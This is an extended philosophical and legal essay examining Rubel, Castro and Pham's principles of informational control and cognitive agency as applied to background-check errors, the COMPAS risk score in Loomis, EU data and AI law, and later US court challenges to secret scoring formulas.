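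Rubel, Castro and Pham connect this principle to a distinction they draw earlier in the book, in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (2021). Local autonomy is control over a particular decision or part of life, while global autonomy is control over one's life as a whole. In their example, Ali's boss ignores her requests for different projects, but she otherwise lives much as she pleases, so she lacks local autonomy at work but keeps her global autonomy. Hardly anyone meaningfully consents to the collection of data for background checks, so people have little local autonomy over it. In Taylor's case, that lack of control spread to her work and her search for housing. Information could help her limit the damage and regain some control over her life as a whole.

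The conditions create a practical problem, however, because Taylor cannot tell whether a report contains an error, or whether she could do anything about it, until she has seen the report. If institutions could demand proof of (d) and (f) before disclosing anything, they could turn away most of the people the principle is supposed to help. To avoid this, they would have to first disclose at least the underlying data to anyone facing a serious decision.

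Knowing about a mistake also helps little if the company refuses to fix it. The Principle of Informational Control therefore adds a defeasible claim to correct false information fed into a decision system. It applies when the system has restricted a person's practical agency, the effects bear heavily on significant parts of her life, and correcting the information would let her undo or mitigate those effects. The claim is again stronger if the system purportedly rests on factors for which she is responsible.

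Under this principle, PublicData.com wronged Taylor when it refused to correct her record. ChoicePoint is a harder case because the drug charge in its sources belonged to the Catherine Taylor in Illinois, and the company matched it to the wrong woman. The principle still applies if we treat the employer's hiring process as the decision system and ChoicePoint's report as the false information fed into it. But a lasting remedy would require ChoicePoint to change how it matches people with records, and a claim to correct data does not obviously include that.

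Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that the practical principles do not specify exactly what information a person needs, when other considerations override her claim to it, or who should receive it. Sometimes the recipient should be a lawyer or other representative, and Taylor might also have a claim to have her employer learn about the faults in ChoicePoint's software.

### Information a person needs in order to understand

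Under the Principle of Informed Cognitive Agency, a person has a defeasible claim to information about decision systems that affect significant parts of her life, meaning cases where the stakes are high. This is the only condition, so she does not have to show that the system restricted her or that she could do anything with the information. In the strong version of the principle, her claim has more weight if the system purportedly rests on factors for which she is responsible.

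Rubel and colleagues argue that this principle entitles people to a different kind of information than the practical one does, rather than simply to more, as its few conditions might suggest. Someone trying to get a result changed may need technical detail, such as how the software matches names. To form a judgment about the result, they may need to know only that an algorithm was involved, that it has important limitations, that it is lightly regulated, and which factors mattered most.

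The authors' standard is moral salience, so the more a fact matters morally, the stronger a person's claim to know it. For Arroyo, the salient facts included that an automated system ran the check and that it did not account for her son's condition. CoreLogic's future business plans might have slight moral relevance, but the company's interest in keeping them private would easily outweigh her claim to know them.

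This division is less clear in practice, because a technical detail can be morally important. The software's settings determine whether it treats a pending charge like a conviction, which is one of the first things a rejected tenant would want to know. It is also unclear who should decide which information is salient, because the institution that holds it has an interest in giving a short answer, and the person asking cannot judge the importance of facts she has never seen.

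Arroyo's case is a poor illustration of the cognitive principle. Rubel and colleagues use it because, in their account, she could not have acted on the facts when the landlord refused her son. The court record contradicts this. After learning of the shoplifting charge, she contacted the Pennsylvania court, and in April 2017 she heard that the charge had been dismissed. WinnResidential let her son Mikhail move in that June, ten days after a hearing before the state's human rights commission. The Second Circuit wrote that she could have had the charge dismissed sooner if she had seen the file earlier, and it counted the delay as an injury.

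She therefore had a practical claim under condition (d). Rubel and colleagues also treat her claim as practical later in the chapter, arguing that people should know enough about a mistaken decision to respond to it. It is less certain that the file would have brought her son home earlier, because the trial judge found no evidence that CoreLogic's delay affected what WinnResidential did.

Mikhail's experience in the meantime gives a clearer example of a purely cognitive claim. According to Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, a summary by a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, he stayed in a nursing home about a year longer than necessary. Since no explanation can give that year back, any claim his mother still has to know why it happened must rest on her interest in understanding it.

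### Three objections

Rubel and colleagues consider the objection that, because algorithms affect people in countless ways, their principles might seem to entitle everyone to information about nearly everything. They reply that a practical claim arises only if the system leaves someone more restricted than they would be without it. Spotify's recommendations and Google Maps do not restrict anyone in this sense. Insurance premiums and airline prices are less clear cases. Condition (d) excludes many more cases, and the information that people could still claim under the cognitive principle is less burdensome to provide.

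Their baseline creates a problem for their own example. Without CrimSAFE, WinnResidential might have looked up Mikhail's record by hand and refused him anyway, in which case the software restricted nothing. Comparing his treatment with fair treatment would avoid this result, but they would first have to say what fair treatment includes.

Another objection is that providing the information costs money and most people would never use it. Rubel and colleagues accept that cost counts against a claim to information, just as high stakes count in its favor. But they point out that doctors have to inform patients about treatment even though few then refuse it. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who learns of a risk can refuse the operation, while a job applicant can't realistically refuse a background check.

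Rubel and his co-authors also ask whether their principles cover too little. They imagine DJ, who grows up with enormous advantages that come from child labor, pollution and the deliberate spread of addiction. His parents hide this from him, which limits his cognitive agency. But other members of his society also seem entitled to know what his family did, even if it barely affected them. Neither practical nor cognitive agency easily explains why.

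The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney studied the ads Google showed beside searches for people's names. Those suggesting that a person had an arrest record appeared more often for names associated with Black people, whether or not the person had one. Sweeney noted that the software could have learned this pattern from which ads people clicked. White users have little personal stake in the matter, but Rubel and colleagues think these users have a claim to know about it as citizens.

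To account for this, the authors introduce *democratic agency*, which they define as access to the information people need to play their part in making a democratic government legitimate. Google is not a government, but they argue that its outsized role in modern life, and the effect of its software on how people are treated by race, make its conduct a public concern. They leave the details to a later chapter and give no conditions here like (a) to (d). Without such limits, the argument again risks proving too much, since almost any large company's software could bear on some public question.

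### Critics of a right to explanation

Other philosophers defend a right to explanation on different grounds or reject it. The political philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases it on informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. This is close to practical agency and would support Taylor's claim and most of Arroyo's. It less clearly supports a claim to information that nobody could use. Rubel and colleagues need Hill's argument about the kind lie to support that claim. A reader who finds the step from lying to silence unconvincing could accept Vredenburgh's account and do without the cognitive principle.

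Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. They argue that a right to explanations, whether of particular decisions or of whole systems, would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a right. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science.

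They would therefore reject the step from having an interest in information to having a right to it. Rubel and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they defend a claim that other considerations can outweigh, though they sometimes call it a right. If understanding one's own life is valuable in itself, a better audit or a faster appeal cannot replace it. Rubel and colleagues also face the charge that they single out automated decisions, and they concede that many of their arguments apply to other social and technical systems. Their reply is weakest on how often an explanation is the only safeguard. The cases of Taylor and Arroyo show that background checks can go badly wrong for lack of information, but two cases cannot show how common this is.

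In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Her first point hardly applies to CrimSAFE, where the missing explanation was a shoplifting charge already in the file, but it is more serious for complex machine-learning systems. Rubel and colleagues hold that people's duties to provide information depend partly on what makes a system obscure, so they could accept that nobody owes an explanation that nobody can produce. But they could not accept judging systems by outcomes alone, because they think withholding information can wrong someone even when the outcome is correct.

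David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl start from the decision-maker's duties. In "What We Owe to Decision Subjects", they argue that the first question should be whether decision-makers give the people they judge "due consideration", rather than how transparent a system is. Rubel and colleagues agree in a footnote, and describe practical and cognitive agency as among the features of people that decision-makers ought to consider.

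The two approaches can still lead to different conclusions. The CrimSAFE report on Mikhail included instructions for staff to verify that the records applied to him and then follow the company's screening policies. The on-site employee did not do this before telling his mother that WinnResidential had refused him. Giving her the details would have helped her contest the decision, but the company would still have made it without properly considering his case.

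## What Loomis was owed, and what the law grants

Eric Loomis knew more about his score than Carmen Arroyo first knew about her son's record. He had the three bars of his COMPAS report and a list of 21 questions with the answers entered for him. Rubel and colleagues argue that he still had a claim to more information, and they apply each condition of their principles to his case.

### Loomis and the practical principle

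After the sentence, Loomis had to decide whether to appeal, on what grounds, and whether to seek public support for limiting the use of COMPAS. Rubel and colleagues argue that knowing how the tool produced his score would have helped with all these decisions, which satisfies condition (a). They think COMPAS restricted his practical agency (b) insofar as it played a role in his sentence. A prison sentence plainly bears heavily on a significant part of a person's life (c). On condition (d), they say only that it is "at least plausible" that more information would have let him mitigate the tool's effects.

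That caution is sensible. A lawyer who knew the formula could have argued that it gave too much weight to age at first arrest, but a judge with other reasons for choosing prison might have kept the sentence anyway. Rubel and colleagues add that even learning his score was valid could have helped Loomis, because he could then have put his effort elsewhere. This stretches condition (d), because learning that he had no case against the score would not have mitigated anything.

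Two further conditions would strengthen his claim. Rubel and colleagues think he meets (e), that the system purports to rest on factors for which he is responsible. They also list (f), that the system makes errors, but don't say whether COMPAS meets it. Whether it does depends on what counts as an error. The error in Catherine Taylor's case was another woman's drug charge, and nobody found a comparable mistake in Loomis's file. COMPAS rates some people as high risk who never reoffend, but so does every forecast of this kind, and counting these cases as errors would mean that all risk tools meet (f). The norm group, the people against whom the software ranked Loomis, is a better candidate. They came from six other states, and he could not have discovered this from his report.

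### Three things he had a claim to know

Rubel and colleagues conclude that Loomis had a defeasible claim to assurance that the data entered about him were accurate, evidence that COMPAS was valid for his case, and some explanation of why he received his score.

He already had part of the first because, as Bradley noted, he could check the listed answers. But the core assessment has 137 items, so he could not confirm everything the software might have used. The state could have given him the complete list of answers without revealing how Northpointe weighs them.

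Nobody could have given Loomis the second piece of information in 2013, because Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. That leaves him with two possible claims: that the state must validate COMPAS before judges use it or, more modestly, that he was entitled to know that no such study existed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court granted later defendants the more modest claim by requiring presentence reports to warn that the study had not been done.

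Rubel and colleagues think the practical principle mostly supports giving the information to Loomis's lawyers, who would use it to advance his case. The cognitive principle gives Loomis himself a claim to it. He easily qualifies, since imprisonment is among "the most momentous things that may happen to a person". He should know that a proprietary algorithm was involved, how well it predicts reoffending, and which specific factors led to his sentence.

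### A counterfactual explanation of the score

Rubel and colleagues suggest that the third item, the explanation, could be a counterfactual explanation, a form proposed by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. It names a small change in the facts that would have changed the decision. For the Arroyos, it would be that the landlord refused Mikhail because he had one criminal charge and would have accepted him if he had had none. Such explanations are easy to understand, software can find the relevant change with little computation, and the company can keep its formula secret.

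A counterfactual explanation for Loomis might read as follows. The twelve arrests come from his report, but the scores and the alternative are invented.

> Your general risk score was 8 because your record shows twelve earlier arrests. If it had shown seven, with everything else the same, your score would have been 6.

Loomis would learn from this which entry to check first and roughly how much a mistake in it would matter. He would not learn whom the software had compared him with, how often people who score 8 reoffend, or whether arrests deserve so much weight. Several counterfactuals could also be true at once, and whoever writes the explanation chooses which one he sees. If being ten years older would have lowered his score just as much, an explanation based on age would give him a very different idea of why the tool rated him as dangerous.

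Rubel and colleagues accept that counterfactual explanations sometimes assume too much background knowledge and suit only cases where a person needs a specific decision explained. Loomis's case presents a further difficulty. Mikhail's landlord acted on the CrimSAFE result, so a different result would probably have changed the outcome. Judge Horne weighed the COMPAS score with other things, and only he could say what he would have done with a score of 6. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which is a counterfactual but doesn't explain the score to Loomis.

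### What changed between 2020 and 2021

In their 2020 paper, Rubel and colleagues gave Loomis a broader claim to information. They wrote that his interest in understanding his imprisonment "plausibly includes access to both proprietary and audit information", whether or not it would help his case. In the 2021 chapter, without explaining the change, they see no reason to think that specific information about how COMPAS functions would advance Loomis's cognitive agency. They also say that the court respected his cognitive agency, because it upheld the sentence largely on the ground that Horne had given his own reasons.

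The narrower view fits the standard of moral salience they adopt in the chapter. Most defendants would learn little from a table of statistical weights about whether the court had treated them fairly, and a company's interest in secrecy is a stronger objection to releasing the formula than to releasing a summary of it. There is also a reason to hold the earlier view. If the formula gave great weight to Loomis's age, that technical detail would also be a morally important fact about why the tool rated him as it did.

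Their conclusion about the court is harder to accept, even on the 2021 view. Their own list of what Loomis should know includes how well the tool predicts reoffending, and Horne's reasons did not cover that. Horne also gave the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation, so his explanation included something that neither he nor Loomis could examine. The supreme court's opinion discussed several studies of the tool's accuracy, but it came almost three years after Loomis was sentenced.

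### If the sentence would have been the same

Condition (b) requires that the system restricted Loomis's practical agency, which the authors judge by comparison with a world without the system. If Horne was right that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, the tool did not restrict Loomis's agency by that standard, and Loomis had no practical claim to information about the tool.

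One could reply that a judge's defense of his own sentence is weak evidence. This may save the claim, but it makes the claim depend on a fact that nobody can establish. Another reply is that when Loomis first challenged the sentence, he could not have known whether the score mattered, because Horne made his statement only at a hearing on that challenge. This is a good reason to disclose information before anyone knows whether a score changed the result, but it changes the principle so that a person has a claim whenever a system *might* have restricted him.

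Rubel and colleagues could also drop the baseline and rely on their looser phrase, that COMPAS had "some role" in the sentence. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant for two reasons, each sufficient, and one of them is a false criminal record. She would have been rejected anyway, yet most people would think she should be told about the record and be able to correct it. On this reading, Loomis has a practical claim even if Horne was right. But it would also give people claims about systems that made no difference to them, and the baseline helps limit such claims.

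The choice matters because the 2021 chapter leaves Loomis with little under the cognitive principle. If the score changed nothing and Horne's reasons satisfied Loomis's interest in understanding, his only remaining complaint about information concerns the tool's accuracy. The main wrong would then have to be that the court judged him by a system he could not reasonably endorse. The 2020 paper avoided this problem because its broader cognitive claim did not depend on whether the score made a difference.

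### Does the score claim to measure what he is responsible for?

Rubel and colleagues use responsibility in two ways that seem to conflict. In their third chapter, they object that COMPAS uses facts that defendants are not responsible for, such as a parent's arrest. In the fourth, they say that Loomis's claim is stronger because COMPAS is "best understood" as based on something he is responsible for, his propensity to reoffend.

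The word "purports" in condition (e) removes the contradiction. A system can purport to judge people for their own conduct while using facts about their families, and someone judged that way has even more reason to ask how it works. But COMPAS probably does not purport to judge people for their own conduct. Northpointe's guide, which refers to groups, and the warning in Loomis's presentence report are both evidence that it does not. A propensity is also not something a person does, and if software infers it partly from a man's age, he is not responsible for that part.

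The people who used the score in court came closer to treating it as a judgment on Loomis. The prosecution told Horne that the report showed a high risk of violence and of reoffending, and that these were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". Condition (e) works better if it applies to how officials present a score when they make a decision, whatever the manufacturer says. Otherwise a company could weaken people's claims to information by printing a disclaimer.

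### The rights in European law

Rubel and colleagues also use their principles to justify rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Legal scholars had debated at length whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, but had paid much less attention to why people should have one.

The right to correct inaccurate data (Article 16) follows from the Principle of Informational Control. The right of access (Article 15) follows from the right to correct, because people cannot correct data they have not seen. Access also helps them improve their prospects or make sense of a decision.

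The authors borrow two distinctions about the right to explanation from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. An explanation can describe how a system works in general or why it produced a specific decision, and it can come before or after the decision. Taylor could use a general explanation beforehand to warn an employer that a quick search might confuse her with someone else, or afterwards to ask for a review. Arroyo needed an explanation of a specific decision, because she did not know what she had to defend her son against.

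Wachter and her coauthors hold that nobody can explain a specific decision before it is made. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles reply that people sometimes can, because a complete description of a system that follows fixed rules lets them predict its results. Their point would apply to a formula like the one in COMPAS, since a defendant who had the whole formula and his own answers could work out his score in advance.

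Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Rubel and colleagues call this the right to object, a name the GDPR uses for a different article. They note that "solely" is vague. On one reading, a decision is exempt if a human merely approves the computer's result, while on another the human must be meaningfully involved. Horne gave other reasons for the sentence, so it would probably fall outside Article 22 on either reading. Rubel and colleagues think the right matters most where a formula has to stay secret, because a human reviewer can then check, on the person's behalf, that the decision makes sense.

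None of these GDPR rights would have helped Loomis even if he had lived in Europe. The regulation does not cover public authorities' processing of personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out criminal penalties. A separate EU directive on law enforcement covers that processing. It grants rights to access and correct data and restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not expressly include "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR's does. The GDPR also did not apply to Taylor and the Arroyos, whom the authors use to illustrate its rights, because their cases arose in the United States.

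The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and that is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Northpointe's claim of secrecy received no such review in Wisconsin.

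Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes nearer to Loomis's situation. It gives people a right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in certain high-stakes decisions, and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, and the Act classes some assessments of reoffending and some assistance to judges as high-risk uses. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to take full effect, and lawyers could dispute whether a fixed statistical formula such as COMPAS counts as AI under the Act. In 2021, Rubel and colleagues argued that Loomis should have received something similar to what Article 86 offers, based on their cognitive principle. They had proposed much more in 2020.

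### American courts after Loomis

Houston teachers had more success than Loomis in challenging a secret scoring system. The city's school district rated them with EVAAS, a value-added measure developed by SAS. SAS refused to reveal the formula to the teachers or the district. The district aimed to remove 85 percent of the teachers rated ineffective, and it removed 20 to 25 percent of them in each of the first three years. It also refused to correct mistakes in individual scores. Each score depended on all the others, so correcting one would have required paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might have changed other teachers' results.

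In 2017 a federal court held that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that EVAAS had scored them correctly. Rubel and colleagues describe this as a finding that the district had infringed the teachers' right to fair procedure. The court had only refused to dismiss that claim before trial, and the two sides settled later that year. The court reasoned that if a public body cannot use a secret formula fairly, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions. It did not propose to make SAS disclose its formula.

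The teachers stood to lose their jobs, which is less serious than the loss of freedom Loomis faced. The important legal difference was probably that the Houston court treated the EVAAS scores as the only basis for the dismissals, whereas Horne gave other reasons for the sentence. That distinction makes sense if the question is whether secrecy affected the outcome. It is less persuasive under the principles of Rubel and his colleagues, who give most weight to how much a decision affects someone's life.

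The Kansas Court of Appeals decided *State v. Walls* (2017) three days before the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case. John Keith Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and was due to receive probation. A risk assessment called the LSI-R rated him high risk, so the trial judge placed him under the stricter of two kinds of supervision. Walls objected that he had no violent record and no problem with drugs or alcohol, but the judge let his lawyer see only a cover page with scores for general areas.

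The Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence. It held that state law and due process entitled the defense to the complete assessment, including each question, the answer and the number of points assigned to it. This is more than Loomis received, and it would help a defendant see how much a wrong answer had affected his score. But the ruling has limits as a precedent. The court did not publish it as binding authority, and it excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. Kansas law also allowed the stricter supervision only for people whose LSI-R results were high enough, so no judge there could say that the assessment had merely confirmed what he already thought.

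Jose Rodriguez was less successful in Massachusetts. His lawyers argued in the *Appellant Rodriguez Brief* (2022) that the parole board gave prisoners only heavily redacted summaries of a related assessment, the LS/CMI, and that due process required full access to the scores. In *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court denied him relief on all his arguments, including one about his ten-month wait for the board's decision.

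In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal case in the Southern District of New York, lawyers for a group of prisoners gained access to the secret part of COMPAS. The plaintiffs had received life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles, and New York's parole board had refused to release them. They argued that the board relied on COMPAS without knowing how it treated youth. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had a high score for violent felony risk at 26, although his conviction dated from when he was 13.

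In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the data behind its norm groups and the statistical models for its general and violent risk scales. Northpointe then tried to stop the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, from seeing them. Rudin had publicly criticized COMPAS and tried to work out its formula, and Northpointe said giving her access would threaten the company's "very existence". The court rejected this argument, finding that her review was essential to the plaintiffs' case and that the commercial risk was minimal, since she had never worked for a competitor and would be bound by confidentiality orders. Courts in patent cases often handle secret source code in a similar way.

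This arrangement suggests that a court can protect a company's trade secret and still hold a fair hearing. It also matches Rubel and colleagues' view that technical information should go mainly to a person's representatives. But the orders prohibited the lawyers from showing the material to their clients or discussing it with them. Delima's lawyers could not tell him how the formula treated his age, although they could learn this themselves and use it in court.
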